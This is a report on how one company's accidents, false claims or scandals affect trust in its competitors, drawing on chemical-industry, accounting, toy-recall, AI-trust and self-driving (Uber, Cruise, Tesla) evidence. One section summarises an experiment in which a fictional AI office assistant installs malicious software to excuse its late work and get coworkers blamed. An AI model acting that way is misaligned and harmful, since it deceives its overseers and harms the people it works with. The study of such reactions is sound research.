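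The companies responsible for the accidents lost about 1 percent of their value on average. Other firms' losses depended heavily on when the accident happened. In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Barnett and King left Bhopal out of the 92 because it was so extreme, and used it as a dividing line. A second dividing line came at the end of 1989, when the industry's main trade association introduced Responsible Care, a programme that required members to tell local communities about the risks of their plants and prepare for emergencies.

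| When the accident happened | Average loss to other firms in the same line of business |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal | about 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care | about 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began | close to zero |

An ordinary accident at one company would have cost a bystander company worth $1 billion about $3 million before Bhopal and $11 million after it. Bhopal seems to have made outsiders treat later, much smaller failures as evidence about the whole industry. A director at Monsanto complained at the time that every minor spill had become front-page news. An insurance broker said that Bhopal had given underwriters "an excuse to say no" to anything connected with chemicals, including operations that posed no danger to the public.

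The evidence for the change at Bhopal is weaker than a sample of 92 accidents would normally provide. Only 4 percent of the observations, probably a handful of accidents, come from before Bhopal, while 79 percent come from the period after Responsible Care. Barnett and King's analysis also explains only 1 to 2 percent of the variation in share prices, which is normal for this kind of research because shares move for many other reasons.

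The effects on other firms vary considerably in the earlier research that Barnett and King review. When one drug company recalled a product, the shares of 50 rivals fell by about 1 percent. General Motors lost more when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars than the recalling company did.

### What Responsible Care did and did not protect against

Joining Responsible Care, a programme a company might use to set itself apart from careless competitors, did not protect members when an accident happened elsewhere. They lost just as much as non-members, and if anything slightly more, though the difference could be chance.

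Before the programme, an accident at a trade association member cost other firms about 0.8 percentage points more than an accident at a non-member. Once the programme was running, it cost them about 0.3 points less. When Barnett and King allowed for this change, they no longer found a clear general improvement after 1989. They conclude that most of the benefit came from members containing the damage from their own accidents, rather than protecting themselves from accidents at other companies.

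They suspect that communication was responsible, since people who already understand a plant's risks learn less from an accident there. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the industry improved an emergency centre that put rescue crews in touch with chemical experts. After touring an Exxon plant, the local city manager said he no longer had his earlier fears, though he still thought it "ludicrous" to expect industry to be safe all the time.

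This would also explain why membership did not protect companies when others had accidents. No outside body certified that members followed the programme's rules, so membership was poor evidence that a company was better than its competitors. The results do not depend on whether the programme made plants safer.

Barnett and King did not measure how much any company communicated, so their explanation remains a guess. The timing is also open to doubt, because other things changed around 1990. They tested the obvious alternative, that people were forgetting Bhopal, by adding the time since the disaster to their analysis, and it had no significant effect.

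If their account is right, a company that joins such a programme pays for outreach that mostly benefits its competitors, and it is protected only if those competitors join too.

### When a competitor admits to false accounts

Misstated accounts, unlike accidents, are false claims. In *Investor Perceptions of Financial Misconduct*, Paruchuri and Misangyi (2015) studied 84 cases from 2004 in which American companies had to correct their published accounts because of accounting irregularities. They tracked the share prices of 725 other companies on the day before each announcement and the day of the announcement.

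Shares of companies in the culprit's industry lost 0.27 percent compared with those of companies in other industries. This is about what other companies lost after an ordinary chemical accident before Bhopal. Over five days, however, there was no significant loss. Either the effect faded within a week or it was too small to distinguish from other movements in share prices.

When a company admits that its profits were inflated, other firms may lose value because investors decide the whole industry is less profitable than they thought, rather than because they suspect those firms. To check, the authors looked only at corrections that had raised the company's reported earnings or left them unchanged. Companies in the same industry still lost 0.45 percent of their value relative to the rest. That fits better with what an investment analyst told the authors, which was that analysts check whether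 other firms in the industry might have done the same thing.

Culprits with annual sales below about $1 billion had no measurable effect on their industries, and larger bystanders lost more than smaller ones. The paper suggests that investors generalise more readily from companies they know well. This runs against the idea that famous companies are safer because outsiders know more about them.

Bystander firms with many independent directors on their boards lost more than other bystanders, although the paper predicted that such boards would reassure investors. Firms whose chief executive also chaired the board had no significant loss, even though critics of corporate governance usually dislike that arrangement. The paper had predicted this second result, on the theory that investors see a single boss as strong leadership. The result may reflect investors' attitudes in 2004 more than trust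 in general.

Other companies in the industry had no significant loss if the government was already investigating the culprit when it corrected its accounts, or if someone had forced it to make the correction. Paruchuri and Misangyi argue that an investigation encourages people to blame particular individuals and not the whole industry. But only about 6 percent of the observations involved an investigation, equivalent to roughly five of the 84 cases. And if the investigation was already public, investors may have marked down shares across the industry weeks earlier, when they first heard of it. The finding is a reason to study whether swift enforcement protects other companies, but it is far from proof that it does.

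### Toy recalls and the tone of the press

*Managing the Message* (Zavyalova, Pfarrer and colleagues, 2012) looked beyond investors, at how newspapers and blogs wrote about 45 American toy companies between 1998 and 2007. During that period, 21 of the companies recalled more than 56 million toys. The study used software to count emotionally positive and negative words in about 37,500 articles and blog posts. Each company's score for a quarter was the number of positive articles minus the number of negative ones.

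When a company's competitors recalled about 3.5 million more toys than usual, the company's own balance worsened by roughly 1.5 articles, which is small compared with the average balance of 31 articles on the positive side. The result is also uncertain, because it is significant only at a loose threshold (p < 0.10) and it shrinks and loses significance in a fuller analysis that accounts for how companies responded to recalls. Recalling 635,000 of its own toys worsened a company's balance by about two articles, so each of its own recalled toys harmed its coverage around eight times as much as a competitor's did.

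The measure probably exaggerates the spillover, because the software gives each article a single score and applies it to every company named. A grim report on a Mattel recall that mentions Hasbro once would count as negative coverage of Hasbro, whatever it says about Hasbro. The researchers checked 100 articles by hand and found only three in which the overall tone was wrong for a particular company. They also argue that readers may not separate the company being criticized from others named in the article. Even if that is true, the study cannot show whether journalists themselves had come to think worse of the bystander.

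Companies that recalled toys got less bad press when their competitors were also recalling toys, an effect Zavyalova and colleagues call "safety in numbers". If exaggerated safety claims work the same way, each exposure makes the next one do slightly less damage to the company responsible, while making things slightly harder for honest companies.

Announcing charitable donations, awards and sponsorships helped protect companies without recalls from the effects of their competitors' recalls, but announcing production changes or new investigations did not measurably help. For companies with recalls of their own, announcing practical fixes improved press coverage, while announcing good works made it worse. The paper suggests that when an innocent company talks about fixing its factories, it reminds people that it is in the same business as the guilty one. This is discouraging for anyone who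 hopes the press will reward a careful company for explaining its safety work, though toy companies' press releases are very different from technical evidence.

### What these measures show about a regulator's trust

The estimates range from a third of annual sales to a fraction of one percent of share value, partly because they measure different things. The Volkswagen figure comes from one very large scandal and excludes the customers that other firms gained. The share-price figures are averages over dozens of mostly minor events and include any such gains. A small average loss could therefore reflect a larger loss of trust partly offset by new customers, or losses at some firms and gains at others.

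A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn. It can fall because they expect customers to leave, insurers to charge more or officials to impose new rules. Even a fall caused by expected rules cannot show whether the regulator has stopped believing the company, since new rules can also bind firms that officials still trust. An agency might also quietly ask a firm for extra tests that cost too little to move its shares. The windows of two to five days capture investors' first guesses, but an agency can take months to change how it works. Some of the companies that matter most also have no share price of their own. Waymo, for example, belongs to Alphabet, whose value depends mainly on other businesses.

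Sales show how people behave when they are spending their own money and can easily buy something else. A car buyer who trusts BMW a little less may still buy one at a discount. A regulator cannot accept a doubtful safety claim in return for a lower price, so a small loss of trust may change nothing or, if it leaves too little trust for approval, block a product entirely. An official who had read the road tests also knew that the BMW had passed, and so had less reason than most buyers to distrust it because of Volkswagen. But officials are blamed if they approve something that turns out to be dangerous, which could make them more suspicious than customers. It is unclear which of these matters more.

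The tone of press coverage is even further removed. Bad coverage can push politicians to act, and they can put pressure on regulators, but an agency with its own inspectors can find out how a company behaves without relying on the press.

None of these studies directly tested whether regulators became stricter with other companies after one company's false claim came to light. Researchers could check whether the agency took longer over other companies' permits, inspected them more often or asked them for more documents, compared with similar companies under a different agency. The nearest evidence is a remark by Barnett and King, writing in 2008, that American regulators had not approved a new nuclear power plant since the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. But utilities had also stopped ordering new plants for most of that time, so regulators had no new proposals to approve.

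## Do people hold one AI system's failure against all the others?

Share prices, sales and press coverage are indirect evidence of what people believe about a bystander firm. Psychologists can ask people directly, and a few have done so for AI. In their experiments, an AI system behaves badly or makes a mistake, but nobody catches its developer making a false claim, so the results apply to overclaiming only by analogy.

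### An assistant that sabotages the office

In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) had 720 Americans read a short story about an office assistant that was either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant installed malicious software on company equipment so that it could blame the damage for its late work, and managers scolded many of its coworkers for poor performance. In the other version, it installed ordinary software by the standard procedure and nothing went wrong.

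Participants then rated the assistant and its whole group (either chatbot assistants or human personal assistants) on scales from 1 to 7. They judged how likely each was to act badly (such as by doing something illegal against orders), how likely each was to act well (such as by saving someone in danger), and whether each deserved moral concern.

The sabotage made people think worse of the whole group on all three measures. It explained 13 percent of the variation in ratings of bad behaviour, 6 percent for good behaviour and 2 percent for moral concern, leaving aside variation due to the experiment's other factors. By psychologists' usual conventions, 13 percent is close to a large effect and 2 percent is a small one. Blame spread to chatbots somewhat more than to human assistants, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

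In a second study with 684 people, the assistant had a name, Ezal, which a pilot study had found neither strongly human nor strongly machine-like. This time participants rated "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general". They still rated AIs worse after sabotage by an AI, but they did not rate humans worse after sabotage by a human.

| Group rated on how likely it is to act badly (1 to 7) | After normal behaviour | After sabotage by a member | Rise |
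|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants (first study) | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| Human personal assistants (first study) | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
| AIs in general (second study) | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
| Humans in general (second study) | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

The rating of the AI called Ezal rose by 2.79 points. Judging by that increase, AIs in general received about 40 percent as much blame as Ezal. In the second study, the difference between AIs and humans was significant on all three measures and explained 4 percent of the variation in ratings of bad behaviour.

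Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, but even after reading about the sabotage, people rated AIs less likely than humans to act badly. They had started with a better opinion of AIs and lowered it more than their opinion of humans. A similar result would follow from the worked example with the regulator, because people learn little about humanity from one more bad human, while most have little experience of AI to weigh against a bad story. The researchers also suggest this explanation, and add that people may see AIs as all alike, but they tested neither.

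Unlike the first study, the second gave the assistant a name, asked about a much broader group and had everyone rate both AIs and humans, so it is unclear which change stopped blame from spreading among humans. The first study is probably the better guide to competing developers, since companies in one business are a narrow group, like personal assistants. Blame spread within that group even when its members were human, so spillover between AI companies doesn't require people to have any special prejudice against AI.

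### A wrong calculation in a government office

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments, mostly about errors in public benefits, with 3,724 people. In one, participants read a news story, adapted from a real case, about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky. The average rating was 5.32 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

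Two similar experiments, one with a nationally representative sample and one with people who worked or had trained in technology, found gaps the same size as the first, about a third of a standard deviation. At that size, a random reader of the algorithm story would expect more errors than a random reader of the human story about 60 percent of the time. In the later benefit experiments, the gap was sometimes nearly twice as large. People who had read about an algorithm's error were also less willing to apply for benefits that another algorithm would calculate.

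Longoni and colleagues call this greater spread of blame "algorithmic transference". However, they had no comparison group that read a story without a failure, so some of the gap may come from people who already expected algorithms to make more mistakes than clerks. In several experiments, the researchers told all participants that 35 to 40 percent of such calculations were inaccurate, and the gap remained. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because participants could still think that algorithms did worse than that average. The sabotage experiments did include a story in which nothing went wrong, so they are better evidence that a failure changes people's minds.

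The researchers think people generalise more about algorithms because they see them as more alike. Participants did rate algorithms as more similar to one another than people doing the same job (5.60 against 4.46). When the researchers said that the states used different contractors and that their algorithms had little in common, the expected error rating for the second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a person. But they also told participants that the algorithms would be hard to group together, which came close to telling them the desired answer. A developer that says it is unlike its disgraced rival would be less convincing than a neutral researcher, because it has an obvious interest in saying so.

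The gap also disappeared when a person would make the final decision with the second algorithm's help. The rating was then 4.30, compared with 5.39 for an algorithm deciding alone. People may have expected the person to catch mistakes, and could still have thought just as badly of the algorithm.

People who were comfortable with new technology showed no significant gap. Knowing more about AI, as measured by a 16-question test, made no difference, and the technology workers generalised about as much as everyone else. Technical training might therefore do little to stop an official from generalising unfairly, unless the official also knows something about the particular system.

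A smaller follow-up experiment with 299 people is the most relevant to companies because it compared mistakes made by an algorithm, a person or a brand. Ratings of expected error by another member of the same group were 5.14 for algorithms, 4.46 for people and 4.21 for brands. The difference between people and brands could be due to chance. Participants mostly attributed the brand's mistake to human decisions. If this holds for overclaims, a false safety claim might reduce trust in other developers less when people blame it on dishonest managers than when they see it as a failure of AI. But the experiment was about wrong calculations, and it again had no comparison group for brands without a failure, so it does not show that one brand's scandal leaves trust in others intact.

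People who use AI systems firsthand can also hold one system's failure against others. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people worked with several algorithms on tasks such as forecasting. Poor results from one algorithm made them less willing to use others, even unrelated ones.

### Can people tell AI companies apart?

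A careful AI company can benefit from its own reputation only among people who know it. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) collected spoken answers to open questions from 1,087 American adults. When asked about six AI companies by name, most had little to say because they didn't know enough to tell them apart. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 90 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT but only 51 percent had heard of Claude, Anthropic's model. When asked whether they would trust Anthropic or the US government more to determine whether a model was safe, 30 percent chose the government, 14 percent chose Anthropic and 56 percent said they weren't familiar enough with the situation.

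People who do know the companies rate them very differently. In a 2026 reputation ranking of 100 highly visible companies, Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th (Axios, 2026). The Harris Poll, which produced the ranking, bases each score on about 325 people who say they are at least somewhat familiar with the company. Anthropic's score therefore leaves out the many Americans who have never heard of it.

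A company's good reputation may not extend to its chief executive. According to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026), more than three-quarters of Americans aged 18 to 34 did not trust Anthropic's Dario Amodei to act responsibly with AI. About 70 percent also distrusted OpenAI's Sam Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, so the distrust was not limited to Anthropic's CEO, the only one mentioned in the headline. Some respondents may distrust AI bosses in general, including ones they know little about.

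The public has a poor opinion of the AI industry as a whole. Verasight found that 37 percent of Americans thought AI companies did more harm than good, while 27 percent thought the opposite. Only 9 percent thought the companies' proposals for regulation were mainly meant to protect the public. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that most Britons had negative opinions of AI firms, though tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular.

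Some surveys measure trust in AI companies as a group, so they can detect distrust of the industry but cannot show whether people trust one developer more than another. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), for example, averaged the answers to three questions about companies or creators in general. One question mentioned OpenAI, but only as an example.

Even surveys that name companies mostly measure what people think at a single point in time. OpenAI and Anthropic could have very different reputations and still both lose trust after a scandal at a third company. To detect spillover, a pollster would have to ask about the same companies before and after the scandal, and account for other news in between.

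Reactions to a scandal at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, suggest that people sometimes blame one company in particular. The pollster Slingshot Strategies told respondents that xAI's chatbot Grok had created and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, many without their consent, and more than 23,000 of children. Many respondents blamed Musk personally. But the question named him, and the pollster did not ask whether the incident changed anyone's opinion of other AI companies, so those who blamed Musk may also trust his competitors less.

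The same poll may show a contrast effect. Pollsters told respondents that Anthropic had refused to let the military use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and that the government had then blacklisted Anthropic and signed a deal with OpenAI. One man answered that "OpenAI are traitors to humanity and Anthropic should get a medal." That dispute was about what the companies were willing to do, which outsiders could see for themselves, whereas few could check competing claims about test results.

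### An experiment on false safety claims

None of these studies tested whether a company's false safety claim changes how a regulator judges another company. The experiments measured people's first reactions to invented or adapted stories, mostly among the general public. Participants also knew almost nothing about the second system, whereas a regulator would normally have a file on it. The results have conflicting implications for overclaims, because the effect of human wrongdoing spread within an occupation in the sabotage study, while the effect of a brand's mistake seemed to spread less than that of an algorithm's.

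A better experiment would recruit officials who review safety evidence, along with members of the public for comparison. Each participant would read one of four news stories about an invented AI developer, company A.

| | Nobody comes to harm | A's system injures someone |
|---|---|---|
| **A's safety claim was accurate** | An outside test confirms the claim | A had openly reported the risk |
| **A's safety claim was false** | An outside test exposes the claim | A had hidden the risk |

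Everyone would then review the same application from company B, an invented competitor. It would contain a safety claim and B's own test report. They would estimate the chance that B's evidence supports its claim, and then approve the application, ask for specific further tests or reject it. Their choice would show whether any loss of trust is large enough to affect the decision.

If trust in B is lower after a false claim than after an accurate one, even when nobody is harmed, the false claim itself causes spillover. The stories with an injury would show whether trust in B falls further when A hid the risk than when A had warned about it, a comparison the Cruise case could not provide. Some participants should also read about a false claim by a company outside AI, to check whether any story about dishonesty makes people more suspicious of everyone.

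Some participants would also see an outside audit of B, which in the worked example cut the loss of trust from 13 percentage points to 6. If participants' estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points, an 80 percent chance of detecting each drop would require about 60 people per story without the audit and 270 per story with it. That makes roughly 1,300 officials, before adding the public or the story from outside AI. Researchers could recruit fewer officials if each reviewed several applications, but the officials might then guess the study's purpose. The researchers should also repeat the questions a few weeks later, since a regulator may take months to decide on a real application.

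## What has happened in self-driving cars?

Self-driving cars provide rough real-life versions of that experiment. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, Cruise left the worst part of a crash out of its reports to federal investigators in 2023, and Tesla spent years selling driver-assistance software under names that California ruled misleading in 2025. A case counts as harm from an overclaim only if outsiders learned about a false claim and then treated a bystander firm differently for reasons other than its own faults.

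### Uber's fatal crash in Tempe

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, and Uber halted its tests in four cities. The following month AAA, a federation of American motoring clubs, asked drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) reported that 73 percent said yes, up from 63 percent in December 2017. The rise was steepest among millennials, from 49 to 64 percent.

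A change that large is unlikely to be due to chance. AAA questioned just over 1,000 adults in April, and if the December sample was about as big, sampling error alone would rarely move the result by more than 4 points. But the figure had earlier fallen 15 points in less than a year, from 78 percent in early 2017, so the later rise may also be partly unrelated to Tempe.

Tweets also became much more negative after the crash. *Effects of the autonomous vehicle crashes on public perception of the technology* (Penmetsa, Sheinidashtegol and colleagues, 2021) used software to score the tone of 1.7 million tweets from the 15 days before and after the crash. The share of negative tweets rose from 14 to 46 percent for those about "self-driving" or "autonomous" technology, and from 19 to 30 percent for those about Uber. The increase was about three times as large for the technology, but many tweets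 about Uber are probably about ordinary rides, which would hide some of the damage to the company's reputation. The software may also have given negative scores to tweets that only reported the death, whatever their writers thought of self-driving cars.

Neither measure can isolate the effect of Uber's crash, because a Tesla Model X using Autopilot crashed in California the same month and killed its driver. Penmetsa and colleagues studied the two crashes together, and AAA's April survey came after both.

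People were reacting to deaths, not to the discovery that Uber had said something false, so this would not be a case of overclaiming even if the measurement were perfect. AAA's question also named no company. Respondents could have had Uber's cars in mind, so the 10-point rise includes the damage to Uber as well as any spillover to Waymo.

By February 2025, the share of people who were afraid had fallen to 61 percent, according to The Daily Upside. But 13 percent said they would trust a driverless car, compared with 20 percent just after the Tempe crash. If the two surveys are comparable, the undecided share grew from 7 to about 26 percent.

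### What Cruise showed regulators

Unlike the Uber case, the Cruise affair clearly involved a false statement. Luu, a software engineer, published notes on the 200-page report by Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate. The notes give an hour-by-hour account of what the company knew.

At 3:45 a.m. on October 3, about six hours after the crash, a Cruise director told colleagues in a chat that the car had kept driving after the collision, apparently with the pedestrian underneath. The full 45-second video was in the same chat by 6:28. At 6:45 the chief executive and the head of communications discussed whether to correct the company's press statement or give journalists the full video, and decided to do neither. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise began briefing officials that day.

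In its meetings with the mayor's office, NHTSA and the DMV, Cruise played or tried to play the full video. A poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing all of it, and nobody from Cruise described what the officials had missed. That afternoon, Cruise played the same video several times, without technical problems, to San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire department. Those officials noticed the dragging and asked about it.

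This gives Cruise's explanation some support, since a company determined to hide the dragging would probably not have shown it to the police. But the connection had already caused trouble in the first meeting of the day, and staff still did not mention the dragging in the next two.

Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents, but did not interview any regulators. In the passages that Cruise published, the firm found that the evidence "does not establish" an intent to mislead regulators, which is weaker than finding that there was none. It named an "us versus them" attitude towards officials as one cause of Cruise's failings.

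The two written reports that left out the dragging are harder to excuse. Cruise filed the first about an hour after it had uploaded the full video to NHTSA. A paralegal filed the second eight days later, without instructions to add anything. A third report, filed on November 2, included the dragging.

Cruise's admission in 2024 concerned this written record. The company agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement (Claims Journal, 2024). In such an agreement, prosecutors file a charge but later drop it if the company keeps to the terms. The charge included an element of intent, which is hard to reconcile with the more lenient view of the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The two differ partly because Quinn Emanuel concentrated on the spoken briefings.

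California's utilities commission, which also regulates robotaxis, separately accused Cruise of withholding information and making misleading public comments. Cruise settled that case for $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

Many people first heard of the dragging when the DMV suspended Cruise on October 24, but Forbes had reported it on October 6, citing a local politician. For anyone who had read that report, the main news on October 24 was the accusation that Cruise had concealed the dragging. Polling the same people about Waymo on October 5, October 20 and October 30 might have separated their reaction to the dragging from their reaction to the alleged concealment.

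### What changed for Waymo after Cruise's suspension?

The California DMV first responded by suspending Cruise's driverless permits, and it did not restrict other companies' driverless cars. CBS News' *California DMV suspends permits for Cruise driverless robotaxis* noted that Cruise kept its permit for testing with a safety driver.

Autoblog (2023) called the suspension a major setback for General Motors and the young self-driving industry. A year later, when Cruise admitted filing the false report, a federal prosecutor said that companies with self-driving cars must be "fully truthful in their reports to their regulators". Broad statements like these may encourage people to think of the companies as a group, but they don't harm Waymo unless customers or officials act on them.

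Waymo kept growing. Molla (2025) reported that it operated in five cities in August 2025 and had a permit to test in New York. Petrow-Cohen (2026) reported that it was in ten cities by February 2026. According to S&P Global (2025), it was the only company offering paid, fully driverless rides in the United States as of December 2025.

This growth rules out a lasting, industry-wide freeze, but not a smaller or shorter loss of trust. Waymo might have received some permits sooner, or with fewer conditions, if Cruise had been honest. A researcher could test this by comparing how long California's agencies took to process Waymo's applications, and how many documents they requested, before and after October 2023. A similar comparison in Arizona would help separate the effect of the scandal from changes in Waymo's own plans.

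Waymo may also have gained from the scandal. Cruise stopped all its driving nationwide, so people in San Francisco had one fewer driverless taxi company to choose from. Like firm B in the earlier example, Waymo could have gained riders even if people trusted it less, so its growth isn't evidence that the scandal improved its reputation.

Cruise's conduct could also have hurt its competitors by prompting new rules for the whole industry. But officials did not need a new rule to punish Cruise, because it had broken an existing duty to report crashes. By late 2025, NHTSA was working on simpler regulations that would make room for driverless taxis, according to S&P Global. The change of administration in January 2025 may explain this easing better than anything Cruise or Waymo did.

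As time passes, any strictness towards Waymo, such as a request for more evidence, also becomes more likely to be a response to its own record rather than to Cruise's. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica during school drop-off hours, and federal officials opened an investigation. Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis, But Only When They Show Up* notes that Waymo cars have also been involved in fatal crashes.

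The false statement in this case was clearly exposed, but there is little evidence that it made regulators stricter with Waymo.

### "Autopilot" and autonowashing

Tesla's case is useful because it concerns advertising. Tesla drivers have died in crashes with Autopilot on, but the dispute over the names Tesla gives its driver-assistance features does not depend on any one accident.

Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0, where a human does all the driving, to Level 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere. Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving are Level 2, which means the car can steer and control its speed but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Waymo's taxis are Level 4 because they drive without anyone at the wheel, but only in certain places.

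In 2020, the researcher Liza Dixon popularised the word "autonowashing" for marketing that blurs this difference. She modelled it on "greenwashing", in which a company exaggerates how much it does for the environment. Her definition, quoted by Gizmodo Australia, is the gap between how media and marketing present vehicle automation and the car's actual abilities and need for human supervision. The definition covers journalists as well as manufacturers, so a company can benefit from autonowashing that it did not do itself.

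In TNW's *Autonowashing and the dangers of putting too much trust in 'self-driving' cars* (2020), Dixon describes how the damage unfolds. Drivers wrongly think they understand a car, so they trust it too much, take their hands off the wheel and stop paying attention. Some have bad experiences, and eventually customers stop believing the promises and stop buying the cars. She also found that most consumers see all "autonomous" vehicles as the same, whatever their level of automation. If that is right, people disappointed by a Level 2 car may also trust a Level 4 taxi less, even though it works quite differently.

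Like Tesla, Mercedes-Benz has overstated what its cars can do. In 2016 it advertised its E-Class as a car that could drive itself. The campaign began around the time a Tesla driver, Joshua Brown, died in a crash with Autopilot engaged. Consumers complained, the FTC became involved and Mercedes withdrew the advertisement. The Tesla crash may have made people less tolerant of Mercedes' claim, but that would not be a case of overclaiming harming an honest company, because Mercedes' claim was also misleading.

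The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, tested whether the name of a Level 2 system affects what drivers think is safe to do while using it. *What's in a name?* describes a 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 drivers, each asked about two of five systems chosen at random. Drivers heard the name of each system but not its manufacturer or any other information. *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (IIHS, 2019) reports that 48 percent of those asked about "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33 percent or fewer for each of the other names. About 800 people answered for each name, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

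More people also thought that each of the other risky behaviours in the survey, including texting and reading a book, was fine with "Autopilot" than with any other system. Six percent thought it would be fine to take a nap, compared with 3 percent for the other systems.

The survey also shows how little people can learn from a system's name. One of the other four systems was Cadillac's Super Cruise, which General Motors designed for long stretches of hands-free driving, as long as the driver watches the road. Drivers were therefore more likely to think hands-free driving was safe with Autopilot, which required hands on the wheel, than with Super Cruise, the only one of the five systems that allowed it.

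Because people did not know which company made which system, the survey measured the effect of the word "Autopilot" and not of Tesla's reputation. It therefore cannot show whether the word makes people expect too much from other companies' cars. As many as a third of people thought hands-free driving was safe with systems that had more modest names, so Tesla's choice of words is not the only source of confusion. Owners can be confused too. The institute later surveyed about 600 Cadillac, Nissan, Infiniti and Tesla owners who regularly used such systems, and titled its summary *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*.

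### California's ruling and Tesla's defence

California's DMV filed accusations against Tesla over its advertising in November 2023, a month after it suspended Cruise. The timing is weak evidence that Cruise's suspension affected how the DMV treated Tesla, because the DMV had been investigating Tesla's advertising since 2021 and the advertising was reason enough to pursue the case.

On December 16, 2025, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ruled that Tesla's product names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading and broke state law. According to the department's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), Tesla had claimed in its marketing from May 2021 that the system could make short and long trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not do this when Tesla advertised it, and the department found that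 they still could not.

According to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*, the administrative law judge who heard the case found that the name "Autopilot" followed "a long but unlawful tradition" of using ambiguity to mislead, whereas "Full Self-Driving" was "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual".

The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV permanently set aside the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to stop misusing "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for 30 days. Tesla had already renamed its other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (February 17, 2026) confirmed that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would avoid the suspension.

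Four days earlier, Tesla had sued to overturn the ruling and win back the right to use both names. Tesla mainly argues that its customers knew what they were buying. According to its court filing, nobody could buy or use either product without seeing "clear and repeated statements" that it did not make the car autonomous. Tesla also argues that the DMV never proved that consumers were confused, and that the department had known about "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" since 2016. The company had said in December that "not one single customer" had come forward with a problem.

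The judge had already answered part of this by saying that the DMV may act to prevent deceptive advertising without first finding someone who was deceived, according to Attack of the Fanboy. But the department's long silence makes it harder for officials to argue that the danger was obvious, even though it doesn't make the names accurate.

Tesla's best argument is the one about disclaimers. The IIHS survey cannot refute it, because respondents heard only a name, while Tesla's customers also saw warnings. A poll that Tesla commissioned for the case is better evidence. Electrek reports that about a third of the buyers polled were at least partly confused about what the systems could do. Electrek is openly hostile to Tesla's lawsuit, and "partly confused" could cover anything from a minor misunderstanding to a dangerous one. Even so, if a third of buyers were confused, the warnings did not prevent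 confusion for everyone.

The warnings matter less for spillover than they do in court, because they can protect buyers without protecting other companies. Someone who has never shopped for a Tesla has no reason to read its order page, but has probably heard the phrase "Full Self-Driving". If that person later learns that the cars can't drive themselves, they may also doubt a Waymo advertisement.

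A separate lawsuit shows how hard it is to establish who saw a claim. California customers accuse Tesla of falsely stating that cars sold since October 2016 had all the hardware needed for full self-driving. In October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let thousands of them sue together (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026). The judges said there were too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen, and did not decide whether the claim was false. The drivers have asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*).

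Researchers who study spillover face the same difficulty. Volkswagen's customers learned of its deception within days, so economists could compare sales before and after. Critics have complained about Tesla's names for its driver-assistance systems since 2014, and people have become disillusioned at different times, or not at all. Without a clear date of exposure, polls can show whether people distrust Waymo as well as Tesla, but they can hardly show that Tesla's names are the reason.

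### Does distrust of Tesla reach Waymo?

In August 2025, Slingshot Strategies asked 8,000 Americans how Tesla's Full Self-Driving feature affected their interest in buying a Tesla. Thirty-five percent said it made them less likely to buy one, 14 percent said more likely, and the rest said it made no difference (Newsio, 2025).

This could be a reaction to exaggerated claims, but some people may not want a car that steers itself, and others may dislike Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk. Nearly six in ten American adults had an unfavourable view of him in a January 2026 Pew poll, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

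In the same August 2025 survey, about 70 percent said they would not ride in a robotaxi. Molla noted that this result had hardly changed since early summer, although Tesla had since launched a robotaxi service in Austin, where witnesses saw the cars make dangerous driving decisions. The stable result could mean that Tesla's troubled launch did little harm to other developers. However, news reports differ on whether that summer's polling asked about Tesla's robotaxis or all robotaxis. If people were refusing only Tesla's, their answers don't show whether distrust spread to Waymo.

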